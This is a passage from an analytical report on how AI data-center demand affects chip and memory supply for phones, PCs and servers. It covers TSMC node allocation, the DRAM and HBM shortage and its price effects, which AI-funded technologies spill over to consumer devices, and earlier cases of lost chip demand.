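Shares of revenue can exaggerate how much N5 customers lost. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, N5 fell from 36% of TSMC's wafer revenue to 28%, while N3 rose from 25% to 33%. But TSMC's total revenue grew from about $35.9 billion to $46.7 billion. Applying the shares to those totals, N5 brought in about $13 billion in both quarters, while N3 rose from $9.0 billion to $15.4 billion. Most of N3's growth therefore can't have come from a fall in N5 revenue. New tools, higher productivity and higher prices could all have contributed.

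TSMC's conversion of N5 lines to N3 shows that AI demand for one node can affect customers of an older one. A fall in that demand could help those customers, because TSMC could stop converting N5 lines. It could in principle turn some N3 lines back, but it would be paying to make a cheaper product and leaving some newer tools unused, so it would probably look for more N3 customers first.

### Buildings, machines and substrates

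New chipmaking tools have to be installed in cleanrooms, the dust-free halls of a fab. Cleanroom space was a main limit on N3 production in 2026, and Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run its N3 lines beyond their nominal capacity in the second half of the year. TSMC was also sending some steps of N3 production to other fabs.

A cleanroom is easiest to reassign before the tools arrive. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC ups revenue guidance and capex buoyed by multiyear AI megatrend* describes a Japanese fab that TSMC first planned for N6 and N7, then considered for N4, and now intends to open with N3 in 2028. If AI demand fell, TSMC could change such a plan again or leave the building empty for a while. Memory makers can also choose which products to make, but a phone chip designer can't use a cleanroom in one of Micron's memory fabs unless somebody buys the site and refits it. Micron expects the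 first wafers from its new Idaho fab in mid-2027 and supply from New York only in 2030 or later. Much of this space would therefore open too late to help with the present shortage.

Lithography machines are more flexible, because an EUV machine prints whatever pattern is on its mask. A fab can use it for an accelerator and then for a phone processor with little delay. DRAM makers also use EUV, so ASML can redirect an undelivered machine from a logic fab to a memory fab. Moving an installed machine means taking it apart and testing it again, which probably takes months. High-NA EUV may suit phone chips better than very large accelerators, because each exposure covers half the usual area. A phone processor fits in one exposure, while a very large accelerator die would need two joined together.

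Packaging substrates fall between HBM and logic. PC processors, gaming GPUs, server CPUs and network switches all need high-density substrates made with similar equipment. A finished accelerator substrate has no other use, but the factory that made it can also make smaller ones. If an accelerator's substrate measures 100 by 100 millimeters and a PC processor's 40 by 40, the accelerator's takes about six times the area, before allowing for extra layers or lower yield. A substrate maker could switch to smaller sizes within weeks or months, though equipment for the largest sizes might stand idle. This could change if AI packages move to different materials. Wei said in July that TSMC was working with substrate suppliers on a cheaper alternative to CoWoS that needed about another year to mature.

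The times below are rough estimates and, except for CoWoS, assume that somebody wants the new product.

| Input | Other users | What the capacity could make instead | Time to switch | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS lines | FPGAs, some supercomputer and router chips | Other large, dense packages | Years to build up enough demand | Many lines stand idle |
| HBM stacking and testing | Some high-capacity server memory | Little, though testers have wider uses | Months for testers | Bonding equipment stands idle |
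| DRAM wafers | Phones, PCs, servers and cars | Three to four bits of DRAM per bit of HBM | Months | HBM contract income and high DRAM prices |
| N3 logic wafers | Phones, PCs, server CPUs and cars | Phone processors and CPUs | Months, or longer if customers need new designs | Packaging sales and the highest bidders |
| N2 logic wafers | Phones and high-performance computing | Phone processors and CPUs | Months, or longer if customers need new designs | Volume that helps pay for the node |
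| Cleanroom space | Other products of the same company | Another node or type of memory | Short before tools arrive, a year or more afterward | Refitting costs and delay |
| Lithography tools | Makers of leading-edge logic and DRAM | Almost any chip that needs the same type of tool | Little delay in the same fab, months in another | Production time during a move |
| Packaging substrates | PCs, servers, gaming GPUs and switches | Smaller substrates | Weeks to months | Equipment for the largest sizes |

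## Counting what AI demand takes from phones, PCs and servers

The shortage of DRAM has hurt other buyers more visibly than a shortage of any other input that AI companies buy. By the third quarter of 2026, phone and PC shipments were each about a fifth lower than a year earlier, mainly because memory had become expensive. A slower AI build-out would undo some of this harm, but AI demand isn't the only cause of the shortage.

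### From data center orders to contract prices

AI companies first drew wafers away from ordinary DRAM by buying HBM. Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025) cites a TrendForce estimate that HBM3E, then the newest HBM on sale, cost more than four times as much as DDR5 in the second quarter of 2025. Late that year, cloud companies also began ordering large amounts of ordinary server memory. Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026) links those orders to the growing use of AI models, which need general-purpose servers as well as accelerators to run.

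Memory makers moved their advanced processes and new capacity to HBM and server DRAM. Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) reports that they also sold less to PC makers, some of which had to buy from module makers at higher prices. Laptop sales were weak at the time, which would normally make memory cheaper. But cloud companies were willing to pay more to secure supply, and other buyers had to pay more too or lose their allocation.

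Most DRAM is sold under contracts that fix the price for months. TrendForce estimated that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025, then forecast rises of 90–95% and 58–63% for the next two quarters. At the midpoints of these ranges, the price would multiply by about 4.6 in nine months (1.475 × 1.925 × 1.605). Increases then slowed, and TrendForce forecast a rise of 10–15% for the last quarter of 2026.

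The contract price of one 16-gigabit (2-gigabyte) DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. An older 8-gigabit DDR4 chip reached $28 in November, but its price rose only 1.8% that month because PC makers were buying less, according to HeadTopics' *AI 수요에도 D램 상승세 둔화, 낸드 23개월 만에 하락 전환*.

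Many buyers pay less than these prices suggest. At $48 for 16 gigabits, DDR5 costs $3 per gigabit, while the research firm Counterpoint put the average for all DRAM at $1.90 in the third quarter. Long-term contracts probably explain part of the difference. According to TrendForce, as reported in Megaobzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти*, nearly half of the memory customers buy is covered by contracts that limit its price. Smaller buyers are less likely to have such contracts.

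### What dearer memory did to phones and PCs

Memory makes up a larger share of the cost of a cheap device than of an expensive one, so the same rise in memory prices hurts the cheap device's maker more. The Indian Express cites a Counterpoint estimate that memory would make up 43% of the parts cost of phones under $200, and that their parts cost could rise by up to 25% in 2026. Counterpoint expected retail prices to rise by about $30 for cheap phones and $150 to $200 for some expensive ones.

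The research firm Omdia followed the cost of a standard PC that sold for $699 in early 2025. Its figures appear in Mynavi News' *世界PC出荷が約20%減、メモリ・SSDの価格高騰が直撃* (2026):

| | Q1 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All parts | $435 | $699 |
| Memory and storage | about $70 | about $294 |
| Memory's share of parts cost | 5% | 20% |
| Storage's share of parts cost | 11% | 22% |

By the third quarter of 2026, the parts alone cost as much as the whole PC had sold for. Memory and storage accounted for $224 of the $264 increase. Storage costs rose partly because the DRAM shortage led memory makers to convert some of their flash capacity to DRAM, as Evertiq's *DRAMpocalypse* (2026) describes.

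Forecasters were slow to see how far smartphone sales would fall. The Gartner figures below come from The Indian Express. The rest come from The New Indian Express' *Component shortage, product delays to dent smartphone industry growth in 2026*; IDC's *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026* (2026); Popal, Jeronimo and Reith's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026); ETV Bharat's *Smartphones Sales To Fall Again In 2027* (2026); and Mediasat's *IDC прогнозирует рост средней цены смартфона в 2027 году до 682 долларов* (2026).

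| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Phone shipments in 2026 | PC shipments in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before December 2025 | IDC | +1.2% | |
| December 2025 | IDC | −0.9% | |
| February 2026 | IDC | −12.9% | |
| Early 2026 | Gartner | −8.4% | −10.4% |
| May 2026 | IDC | −13.9% | |
| August 2026 | IDC | −16.7% | |
| November 2026 | Counterpoint | −13.9% | |
| December 2026 | IDC | −14.0% | −13.9% |

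In the third quarter, phone shipments fell 22.0% to 255.3 million, the largest fall IDC has recorded, according to IT-Online's *Smartphone shipments tank, with worse to come* (2026). Counterpoint put the fall at 20%. PC shipments fell 20.1% by IDC's estimate, 21.2% by Omdia's and 22.4% by Gartner's. In December, IDC forecast a smaller fall in phone shipments for 2026 than it had in August, but it also cut its 2027 forecast by 72 million phones. It now expects phone shipments to fall another 12.6% in 2027 and PC shipments another 11.2%.

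IDC's original forecast implied about 1.29 billion phones in 2026, and its latest estimate is 1.09 billion. The gap of nearly 200 million is a rough upper limit on the number of phones lost to AI demand that year, because other factors also lowered the total. Apple moved the launch of its basic iPhone from late 2026 to early 2027, and in its May forecast IDC also blamed the war between the United States and Iran.

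Buyers of cheap phones lose the most. IDC expects makers to ship about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. That fall of 353 million is larger than the fall in the whole market, so shipments of phones above $200 should rise slightly, partly because some models that sold for less than $200 now sell for more. iPhone shipments should fall by only 2.8% in 2027. IDC expects the average phone price to reach $682 that year, but the increase exaggerates how much more a buyer pays for the same phone, because cheap phones will make up a smaller share of sales. IDC expects the large makers to raise their prices by 10 to 30%.

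The memory shortage has also reduced demand for logic chips, as Chiam and colleagues expected. *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%* (Wang, 2026) reports a similar fall in phone processor sales.

### Gaming hardware and university servers

Gaming cards use graphics DRAM, which is made on production lines similar to those for DDR5. Demand for graphics DRAM weakened in early 2026 as Nvidia cut sales targets for its RTX 6000 series, but prices still rose. By the end of the year, AI chips were the main source of demand for GDDR7, the newest type, according to TrendForce figures in Megaobzor's *Дефицит оперативной памяти будет сохранен до конца 2026 года*. Memory makers were also phasing out the older GDDR6 and using their best manufacturing processes for server memory.

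Counterpoint's average prices give a rough idea of the cost to console makers. A PlayStation 5 has 16 gigabytes (128 gigabits) of memory, which would cost $26 to $38 at the earlier DRAM price of 20 to 30 cents per gigabit, and $243 at $1.90. Sony's real costs will differ, because the average covers many types of DRAM, including HBM. Unlike a phone maker, Sony can't save money by fitting less memory, because existing games need all of it.

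Universities often have fixed budgets, so they buy fewer machines when memory prices rise. Suppose a laboratory has $1 million for servers with 512 gigabytes of DRAM each, and everything except the memory costs $9,000 per server. At 25 cents per gigabit, the memory adds about $1,000 per server and the laboratory can buy about 100 servers. At $1.90, the memory adds about $7,800 and the laboratory can buy about 60. If it had to pay $3 per gigabit, it could buy about 47.

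### What returning HBM wafers would add

An analyst at Counterpoint told Business Today that SK Hynix gives about 30% of its DRAM wafer starts to HBM, and that the share should reach about 40% by 2027. If the company turned all of those wafers back to ordinary DRAM, its ordinary output would rise by 0.30/0.70, or about 43%. For a smaller cut in HBM, the formula is:

increase in ordinary DRAM = cut in HBM × h ÷ (1 − h)

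Here h is HBM's share of DRAM wafers. At SK Hynix, where h is 0.30, a 10% cut gives 0.1 × 0.30/0.70, or 4.3%. HBM takes three to four times the wafer capacity per bit, but that doesn't change this result because the formula is in wafers.

| HBM's share of DRAM wafers | Gain if all HBM wafers return | Gain from a 10% cut in HBM |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix in 2026, 30% | 43% | 4.3% |
| SK Hynix in 2027, 40% | 67% | 6.7% |
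| All DRAM makers, 23–28% | 30–39% | 3.0–3.9% |

The effect is smaller across the industry than at SK Hynix, which is unusually committed to HBM. Smaller makers, such as Nanya in Taiwan, mostly sell older kinds of memory and have no HBM lines to convert.

But phone and PC makers might not get the extra DRAM, because AI servers also use ordinary memory, and AI agents have increased those servers' need for it. In the third quarter of 2026, HBM revenue nearly doubled, but ordinary DRAM revenue grew faster. IDC estimates that AI orders and multi-year contracts together take about half of memory makers' capacity, including flash.

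Suppose that of every 100 DRAM wafers, 25 go to HBM, 25 to ordinary memory for AI servers, and 50 to memory for other buyers. If AI companies buy 10% less HBM and nothing else changes, they free 2.5 wafers, and other buyers can get 5% more memory. If they buy 10% less of both, other buyers can get 10% more. But if they buy 10% less HBM and 10% more server memory, perhaps because they are building more machines for agents, other buyers gain nothing. A limit on accelerators alone could therefore do much less for phone and PC makers than a slowdown in data center construction.

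### Other explanations for the shortage

Memory makers entered the AI boom with too little capacity. When demand for PCs and phones collapsed after the pandemic, they cut wafer production and postponed new fabs. Micron's average DRAM price fell by almost half in its fiscal 2023, according to Libnanews' *AMR Price* (2026). A memory fab takes three to five years from groundbreaking to high-volume production, so some of the fabs companies postponed in 2023 would have been adding supply by 2026. These cutbacks made the shortage worse, but prices would not have risen nearly as much without the new demand from data centers.

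Higher prices have brought so little extra memory because cleanroom space is limited. Building a fab and its cleanroom takes 18 to 30 months, and installing and qualifying the tools takes another 9 to 15, an analyst at TechInsights told Business Today. The lack of cleanroom space is therefore one reason the shortage is lasting so long, but it isn't an alternative to AI demand as the cause. A fall in AI orders could also help other buyers sooner than a new fab could.

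Stockpiling has affected when memory is sold and when its price changes. In spring 2026, distributors began selling memory they had hoarded, and the spot price of DDR5, which small traders pay for immediate delivery, fell by nearly 30% in a month. A chip cost $37.20 after that fall, according to Kundu's *DDR5 prices drop nearly 30%*. But contract prices continued to rise, and by November the spot price was above $60, which suggests that hoarding was not the main cause of the shortage.

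PC makers also bought early to avoid price rises, and IDC blames this for part of the third-quarter fall in shipments. Gartner disagrees, and ITPro's *Gartner* quotes a Gartner analyst blaming higher prices and scarce components "rather than excess inventory." IDC's explanation is probably partly right for that quarter, but early buying can't easily explain why IDC and Omdia both expect PC shipments to fall again throughout 2027.

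A lawsuit in the federal court for the Northern District of California offers a different explanation. It accuses Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron of unlawfully limiting DRAM supply and driving up prices. Samsung and Hynix pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices. But US law requires evidence of an agreement, and showing that several companies limited output at the same time isn't enough. A similar suit over price rises in 2016 and 2017 failed for that reason.

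Some market reports fit the accusation. TrendForce wrote of suppliers' "disciplined output strategies", and *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that manufacturers "continue to restrict shipments." Han's industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50% for two or three quarters. That forecast is hard to reconcile with others unless it refers only to supply for certain buyers. KB Securities, a Korean broker, expects total DRAM supply to grow by 18% in 2027, according to SBS's *KB증권 "삼전닉스 내년 D램값 40% 상승"…낸드도 30% 오를 듯*.

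Total output doesn't settle whether memory makers conspired to restrict supply, either. DRAM bits sold rose only about 4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which looks low for an industry with record prices. But if a company moves 10 of every 100 wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, its total bits fall by almost 7% even with every production line running. Samsung and SK Hynix have also announced more than $500 billion of investment in new Korean fabs, which would work against any effort to keep memory scarce, though most of that capacity is years away. Diversion to data centers explains the known facts well enough without a conspiracy, but court documents could still change that.

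Memory makers could respond to an AI slowdown by cutting output, as they did when demand fell in 2023. Each has its own reason to cut, so they wouldn't need to conspire. If they idled the wafer capacity that AI companies gave up, phone and PC makers would get little of the benefit.

### When forecasters expect relief

IDC pushed back its forecast of relief by at least a year during 2026. In February, IDC's Popal and Jeronimo (2026) expected memory prices to stabilize by mid-2027 and phone sales to grow 2% that year. By December, the firm expected no relief before the second half of 2028 and thought much of the new capacity opening that year would go first to AI and other servers. Counterpoint also expects better supply in 2028, but doubts that phone sales will return to their old level before about 2030.

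Micron says the shortage will last for several more years. Acer's chief executive, Jason Chen, says such warnings serve to protect memory makers' margins. He expects PC prices to fall in the second half of 2027 as Chinese memory makers add capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *PC shipments tumble over 20% in 3Q26 as chip shortages bite*. Each company stands to gain from its claims, because customers who fear a long shortage sign longer contracts with Micron, and PC makers want lower prices from their suppliers. Chen's date looks optimistic beside IDC's forecast that the average PC price will rise another 15.7% in 2027 and fall only 2.3% in 2028.

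### What slower AI growth would do by the end of 2028

All of these dates depend on AI companies continuing to buy. The November 2026 US elections gave an early indication of what could happen if they didn't. Democrats won both houses of Congress and the governorships of Texas and Georgia, where companies plan many data centers, and investors feared delays. DDR5 spot prices fell for two days, by 0.27% and then 1.09%, and Micron's shares fell 17.5% in a day. Contract prices barely changed. *DDR5 현물가격 '1% 하락', 또 'AI 고점론'…삼성·SK하이닉스 수요 위축되나* explains that in past downturns, contract prices followed spot prices down after a few months.

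A rough calculation shows how much other buyers' DRAM supply depends on AI's growth. It assumes that AI took half of all DRAM capacity in 2026, in line with IDC's estimate, and that total supply grows by 18% in 2027, as KB Securities expects. KB also expects total demand to grow by 25%. If all of that growth comes from AI, AI's demand rises by 50%. The table assumes that AI companies get all the DRAM they want and other buyers get the rest.

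| AI's DRAM purchases in 2027 | Change in DRAM for other buyers |
|---|---|
| Up 50% | −14% |
| Up 36% | No change |
| Up 18% | +18% |
| Unchanged | +36% |
| Down 10% | +46% |

The 14% fall in the top row is close to IDC's forecasts for phones and PCs in 2027, though the match may be partly luck. IDC's figure of one half includes flash and some contracts unrelated to AI, so the true effects could be smaller. In this example, other buyers get more memory even if AI companies keep buying more, as long as AI's purchases rise by less than 36%, twice the growth in supply.

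Retail prices would take longer to respond. Contract prices began rising steeply in the last quarter of 2025, and Gartner thought PC prices fully reflected the increase by the third quarter of 2026. If a fall took the same three quarters to reach shoppers, a drop in AI orders in mid-2027 would make phones and PCs cheaper by spring 2028, somewhat before IDC expects any relief. Retail prices could take longer to fall if AI companies had to honor existing contracts. Builders have already broken ground on about 75% of the US data centers due to open in 2027, but on far fewer of those due in 2028, so a slowdown that spared projects under construction would mostly reduce memory orders for 2028.

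Slower AI growth would very probably make memory cheaper and more plentiful for other buyers by the end of 2028. If the cost of memory and storage in Omdia's standard PC fell halfway back to its early 2025 level, those parts would cost $112 less. A full return is less likely, because memory makers would probably cut output before prices fell that far. Phones under $100 might therefore remain scarce even if AI companies stopped expanding. Popal and Jeronimo consider this market of 171 million devices permanently uneconomical.

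## Tracing which AI-funded advances reach other computing

Slower AI growth would probably give other buyers more memory, but it could also hurt them, because some of the technology in future phones and PCs may depend on money from AI customers. AI chips and phones often contain the same technology, though that alone doesn't show who paid to develop it.

A technology counts here as a spillover from AI if it meets two conditions:

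- AI demand paid for it or brought it forward.
- A product outside AI uses it, or has a dated plan to.

It is hard to check who paid for an advance, because TSMC pools the money from all its customers, but checking which products used it first helps. If a gaming PC contained a technology before any accelerator did, AI demand didn't create it, though AI orders may since have made it more plentiful. AI companies may also have neither created a technology nor increased its supply, and only taken capacity that other buyers wanted.

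| Technology | First products | What AI did | Products outside AI | Spillover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanosheet transistors (N2, A14) | Samsung 3-nanometer chips, 2022 | Scaled N2 and probably helps pay for A14 | Phones, with car chips to follow | Probably |
| Power from the back of the wafer (A16) | Intel laptop processors | Gave TSMC a reason to build its own version | Intel laptops, but none known on A16 | Not yet |
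| Hybrid bonding | Phone cameras, by 2016 | Scaled it | Gaming PCs and MacBooks | Partly |
| HBM | A gaming graphics card, 2015 | Scaled it, then took nearly all of it | Supercomputers | For science, not for phones |
| Low-power server modules | AI servers | Created the module and took phone memory | None known | Not yet |

### Nanosheet transistors

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on a gate controls whether current flows through a silicon channel. Up to N3, TSMC shaped the channel as an upright fin, with the gate on three sides. As fins get smaller, more current leaks through when the switch is off. N2 replaces the fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet, which reduces leakage. Designers can also make the sheets wider for speed or narrower to save power, whereas before they could only add or remove whole fins.

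Samsung began making chips with this kind of transistor in June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and TSMC must have started work on N2 even earlier. AI has had more effect on how many companies use the new transistor. Design & Reuse reports that customers had finalized about 25 designs for TSMC's 2-nanometer process by spring 2026 and were developing more than 70 others. In *TSMC SVP Kevin Zhang opens up on process technology development* (Tom's Hardware), Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, attributes this partly to the cost of electricity, which he calls a data center's largest single cost. That seems doubtful, since the chips usually cost far more. But chips that use less power also let a company fit more computing into a site with a fixed electricity supply.

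N2 has already reached buyers outside AI. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, lists a 2-nanometer processor among the changes in Apple's iPhone 18 Pro. In April, TSMC (2026) announced N2A, a version for cars that should finish safety and reliability qualification in 2028. But Apple alone takes about half of N2, so TSMC would probably have built the node without AI customers, though with fewer fabs.

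AI money probably matters more to A14, because AI has supplied a much larger share of TSMC's profit while that node has been in development. Phone makers will be able to use A14 from 2028. According to 张, Wei said in October that more customers had joined A14's development than had joined N2's at the same stage.

### Power from the back of the wafer

In most chips, the transistors lie under a dozen or more layers of wiring that carry both signals and power. Current passes down through all these layers, and the lowest wires are so thin that some voltage is lost before it reaches the transistors. The power wires also take up space that signal wires could use.

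A16 moves the power wires to the back of the chip. According to an outline published by the VLSI Symposium (2026), a chip conference, TSMC builds the transistors and signal wiring as usual, then flips the wafer over and thins the silicon from behind. It then makes contacts from the back directly to the transistors and adds the power wiring there. Compared with N2P, an improved version of N2, A16 offers 8 to 10% more speed or 15 to 20% less power, and fits 7 to 10% more circuitry into the same area, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC 1.6nm update*.

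Large, hot chips benefit most because they draw so much current. At 0.8 volts, a 1,000-watt accelerator draws 1,250 amperes, and a 4-watt phone processor draws 5. Zhang expects phone makers to keep their power wiring on the front, where it works well enough and costs less. Designers who use A16 have to lay out the whole power network again and deal with hot spots that now lie beneath a layer of wires, which makes the heat harder to remove.

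TSMC benchmarked A16 on an Arm processor core, a type that phones and ordinary servers also use, so the gains aren't limited to AI chips. But no phone or PC maker seems to have announced an A16 product, and TweakTown's *TSMC's first customer for next-gen A16 process is NVIDIA* reports that Apple will go straight to A14. TSMC now expects volume production of A16 in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) quotes Zhang as saying the process will be ready in 2026 but the timing of products depends on customers.

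Some laptops already have backside power from Intel. Digital Citizen's *TSMC's A16 node brings backside power to its Angstrom era chips* points out that Intel uses it in its 18A process. Intel announced the technique in 2021, when it was planning future PC and server processors, and its first 18A laptop chips went on general sale in January 2026. Backside power therefore didn't originate with AI, and it reached laptops without needing AI customers to pay for it. TSMC's version would become a spillover if, for example, a company used A16 for a server CPU that ran ordinary business software.

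### Hybrid bonding and chip stacking

Chipmakers usually join stacked dies with tiny bumps of solder, but hybrid bonding joins them directly. The maker sets copper pads in a layer of insulation on each die, polishes both surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat, and presses them together. The insulation sticks, and gentle heating makes the copper expand until the pads fuse. Since there are no bumps to keep apart, the connections can be much closer together. If the spacing falls from 36 micrometers to 9, 16 times as many fit in the same area. With more and shorter connections, the dies can exchange more data using less energy.

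Sony was using hybrid bonding in phone camera sensors by 2016. In 2022 AMD used TSMC's version, called SoIC, to add 64 megabytes of cache to a gaming processor, the Ryzen 7 5800X3D. Cache is fast memory that holds data the processor needs often, and many games run faster when more of their data fits in it. In 2023, when gamers were already buying processors made this way, AMD used the same kind of bonding in its MI300 AI accelerators.

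Apple's newer packages are a better candidate for a spillover. TechInsights' *Apple M5 Pro Package Analysis* describes a MacBook Pro processor in which separate CPU and GPU dies sit on a silicon interposer. The arrangement resembles CoWoS but uses hybrid bonding instead of solder. TechInsights calls this the first documented use of face-to-face bonding, in which the wired sides of the two pieces meet, in a consumer product. AMD's gaming processors already used hybrid bonding, but they joined the face of one die to the back of another. Counterpoint Research, another teardown firm, thinks Apple's packaging is probably SoIC-mH, while TechInsights identifies it as SoIC-X.

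AI may have helped to bring about that package. In December 2024, TweakTown's *Apple won't use TSMC 2nm chip for M5 chip over high costs* reported that Apple intended to use its new stacked design in both its computers and its own AI servers. TSMC also plans to increase its combined CoWoS and SoIC capacity by more than 80% a year through 2027, according to Design & Reuse, which would more than triple it in two years. AI chips account for much of the demand behind that expansion. AI clearly expanded the use of hybrid bonding, but the MacBook might well have got it anyway, since Apple has paid for packaging development before and could probably have done so again.

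TSMC expects to offer stacks of two A14 dies in 2029, with 1.8 times the connection density of N2 stacks. It hasn't said which products will use them.

### Where HBM and CoWoS came from

HBM and CoWoS had separate origins, and neither began with AI, though both are now closely associated with it.

CoWoS started with Xilinx's multi-die FPGAs, which first shipped in 2011. Xilinx used several dies because a single die of the same size would have contained too many defects. HBM went on sale in 2015 in AMD's Radeon R9 Fury X, a graphics card for gamers. SK Hynix made the memory, and the interposer came from UMC, another Taiwanese foundry, so the card didn't use CoWoS. Nvidia combined CoWoS with HBM in its P100 accelerator in 2016.

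The through-silicon vias that carry signals up and down an HBM stack weren't new either. Samsung began mass-producing server memory that used them in 2014, for customers who needed more DRAM than a normal module could hold.

AI buyers then paid for HBM to get much faster. The memory on the Fury X supplied 512 gigabytes of data per second, while Rubin's supplies 22 terabytes, about 43 times as much. Scientists who run simulations benefit when they buy machines built from AI accelerators, because memory speed limits most of their programs.

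Gamers haven't benefited from it. AMD used HBM in a few more gaming cards, the last in 2019, and then returned to cheaper graphics memory. HBM was already expensive for a gaming card, so AI didn't cause that change, but AI companies' willingness to pay more makes a return to HBM unlikely.

The base die, which passes data between the stack and the processor, has changed more directly because of AI. Memory makers used to produce it on their own DRAM lines. For HBM4, SK Hynix has TSMC make it on a logic process instead, which allows faster and more efficient circuits. Phones and PCs with ordinary DRAM don't need a base die, so this improvement reaches only accelerators and the supercomputers that use them.

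### Phone memory in AI servers

Low-power DRAM, the kind used in phones, runs at a lower voltage than standard server memory. Manufacturers normally solder it beside the processor to keep the wires short, so owners can't replace it. In 2024 laptop makers began using LPCAMM2, a removable module that presses against flat contacts and needs only very short wires. Nvidia and the memory makers then developed SOCAMM, a smaller module for AI servers, and Nvidia uses it with its Vera CPUs.

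SOCAMM is the only one of the five technologies that companies created for AI from the start, but it combines ideas that phone and laptop makers were already using. Ordinary servers could use it to save electricity. But so far its buyers appear to be makers of AI servers and workstations, and no company seems to have given a date for a product outside AI.

In the meantime, the modules add to the shortage. One Vera CPU comes with enough low-power DRAM for 128 phones with 12 gigabytes each. So far, AI buyers have mostly taken existing capacity, but phone makers may eventually gain if AI orders lead memory companies to build more low-power DRAM lines.

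### Why cheap devices stay on old nodes

Even a technology that suits phones may cost too much for most of them. Ignoring differences in yield, the cost of making the same circuit on a new node changes like this:

change in cost per chip = change in wafer price ÷ change in density

A14 fits close to 1.2 times as much circuitry as N2 into the same area. If an A14 wafer costs 20% more than an N2 wafer, a given processor costs about the same to make on either. If the wafer costs 50% more, the processor costs 25% more. The maker of a $1,000 phone can accept that increase in return for better battery life, but the maker of a $150 phone probably can't.

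Makers of cheap devices also can't count on older wafers becoming cheaper. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #TSMC* cites Morgan Stanley's forecast that TSMC would raise the price of a 4-nanometer-class wafer from $18,000 to about $20,000 in 2025, when that process was already in its fourth year of production. TweakTown reported that even Apple kept its M5 chips off the 2-nanometer process because of the cost, and Counterpoint Research places the M5 Pro on N3P.

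TSMC makes cheaper versions of its nodes. Zhang says N3C, which should enter volume production in 2026, saves about 10% before allowing for differences between products. These versions arrive years after the originals, so spillovers are usually slow. Flagship phones get the new transistor first, mid-range phones get it a few years later, and the cheapest phones get it last.

AI buyers' priority for wafers can lengthen the wait. There is little sign of this for flagship phones, which still get new nodes early. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC plans to introduce a new process for phones and PCs every year, but one for AI and HPC only every two years. A longer wait is more likely on N3, where smaller phone and PC makers compete with accelerator makers for wafers. TSMC expects more N3 fabs to start volume production in 2027 and 2028, 张 reports, so the wait should shorten then, or sooner if AI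 orders fall.

### What a two-year delay to A14 would cost

If AI spending fell and A14 entered volume production in 2030 instead of 2028, chip designers would wait two more years for its gains over N2. TSMC promises 10 to 15% more speed or 25 to 30% less power, and a designer can choose one or take part of each.

Most phone buyers would notice the delay as shorter battery life. If the processor uses 30% of a phone's energy, cutting its use by 25 to 30% saves 7.5 to 9% of the total. A phone that lasted 20 hours on a charge with N2 would last 21.6 to 22 hours with A14. A PC owner would more likely notice speed. If the processor were the only limit, a video export that took an hour on N2 would take 52 to 55 minutes on A14. Designers would also have to wait for the extra density, which they could use for more cache, better graphics or a smaller chip.

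Buyers could use improved versions of N2 during those two years. TSMC plans to offer N2U in 2028, with 3 to 4% more speed or 8 to 10% less power than N2P. That reduces A14's advantage to 6 to 12% in speed or 17 to 24% in power, even without counting N2P's own gains over N2.

The loss would last longer if every later node also arrived two years late. Full nodes come about three years apart, so phones and PCs would stay two-thirds of a node behind where they would otherwise be. At A14's rate of improvement, they would lose about 7 to 10% in speed at any given time.

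For someone who buys an ordinary PC, this loss is smaller than the extra $224 that memory and storage already add to the parts cost of Omdia's standard PC. Expensive memory hurts buyers of cheap phones most, but they wouldn't have got A14 in 2028 anyway. The delay would affect them only later, when the node would otherwise have become affordable. A company with thousands of ordinary servers might consider the delay the larger loss, since processors that use 25 to 30% less power would cut its electricity bill every year.

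### Does AI money sustain progress or bend it?

TSMC's executives come closest to saying that AI spending sustains progress for everyone. Zhang says the company will keep offering separate versions of its nodes to suit different kinds of product. Wei expects A14 to be a larger and longer-lasting node than N2. TSMC has a commercial interest in reassuring phone makers, but its plans for phone and car chips have specific dates, which supports what the executives say.

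Other analysts emphasize how AI is changing the direction of chip development. Hutcheson (2026), in *The Chip Insider®–Apple, Nvidia, and TSMC*, calls TSMC's April roadmap the first split in the industry's roadmap since 1992, with one branch for mobile chips and another for AI and HPC. Cost and power limit the mobile branch, while performance and heat limit the AI and HPC branch. Hutcheson admires the plan and doesn't claim that it will hurt phone users. Thompson and Spanuth's argument about slow and fast lanes gives a reason to worry that it might, because buyers on a separate branch may have to pay for its improvements alone.

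How much they would have to pay depends on what the branches have in common, and so far the branches share the most expensive part, the transistor. A16 uses N2's type of transistor and its design rules. A13, for phones and PCs, and A12, for AI and HPC, are both versions of A14. AI customers' spending on the A14 transistor therefore helps phone makers too, while their spending on the power wiring on the back of the chip mostly doesn't. Packaging is more divided, between CoWoS and InFO, though Apple's M5 Pro shows that a method used in one branch can be adopted in the other.

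If AI customers left, TSMC could cancel A12 without much harm to phone makers. But phone and PC makers would have to pay a larger share of A14's cost or wait longer for it.

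## Learning from earlier losses of a main source of demand

Chipmakers have lost large groups of buyers before. Ethereum miners stopped buying graphics cards in 2022, internet and telecom companies cut their spending in 2001, and phone and PC makers ordered much less memory in 2022 and 2023. Prices fell sharply each time and several chipmakers cut investment, but the next generation of chips arrived on time or up to about a year late. None of these buyers had quite the role that AI companies have now, so these cases are only a partial guide to the effects of an AI slowdown.

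### Why Ethereum needed graphics cards

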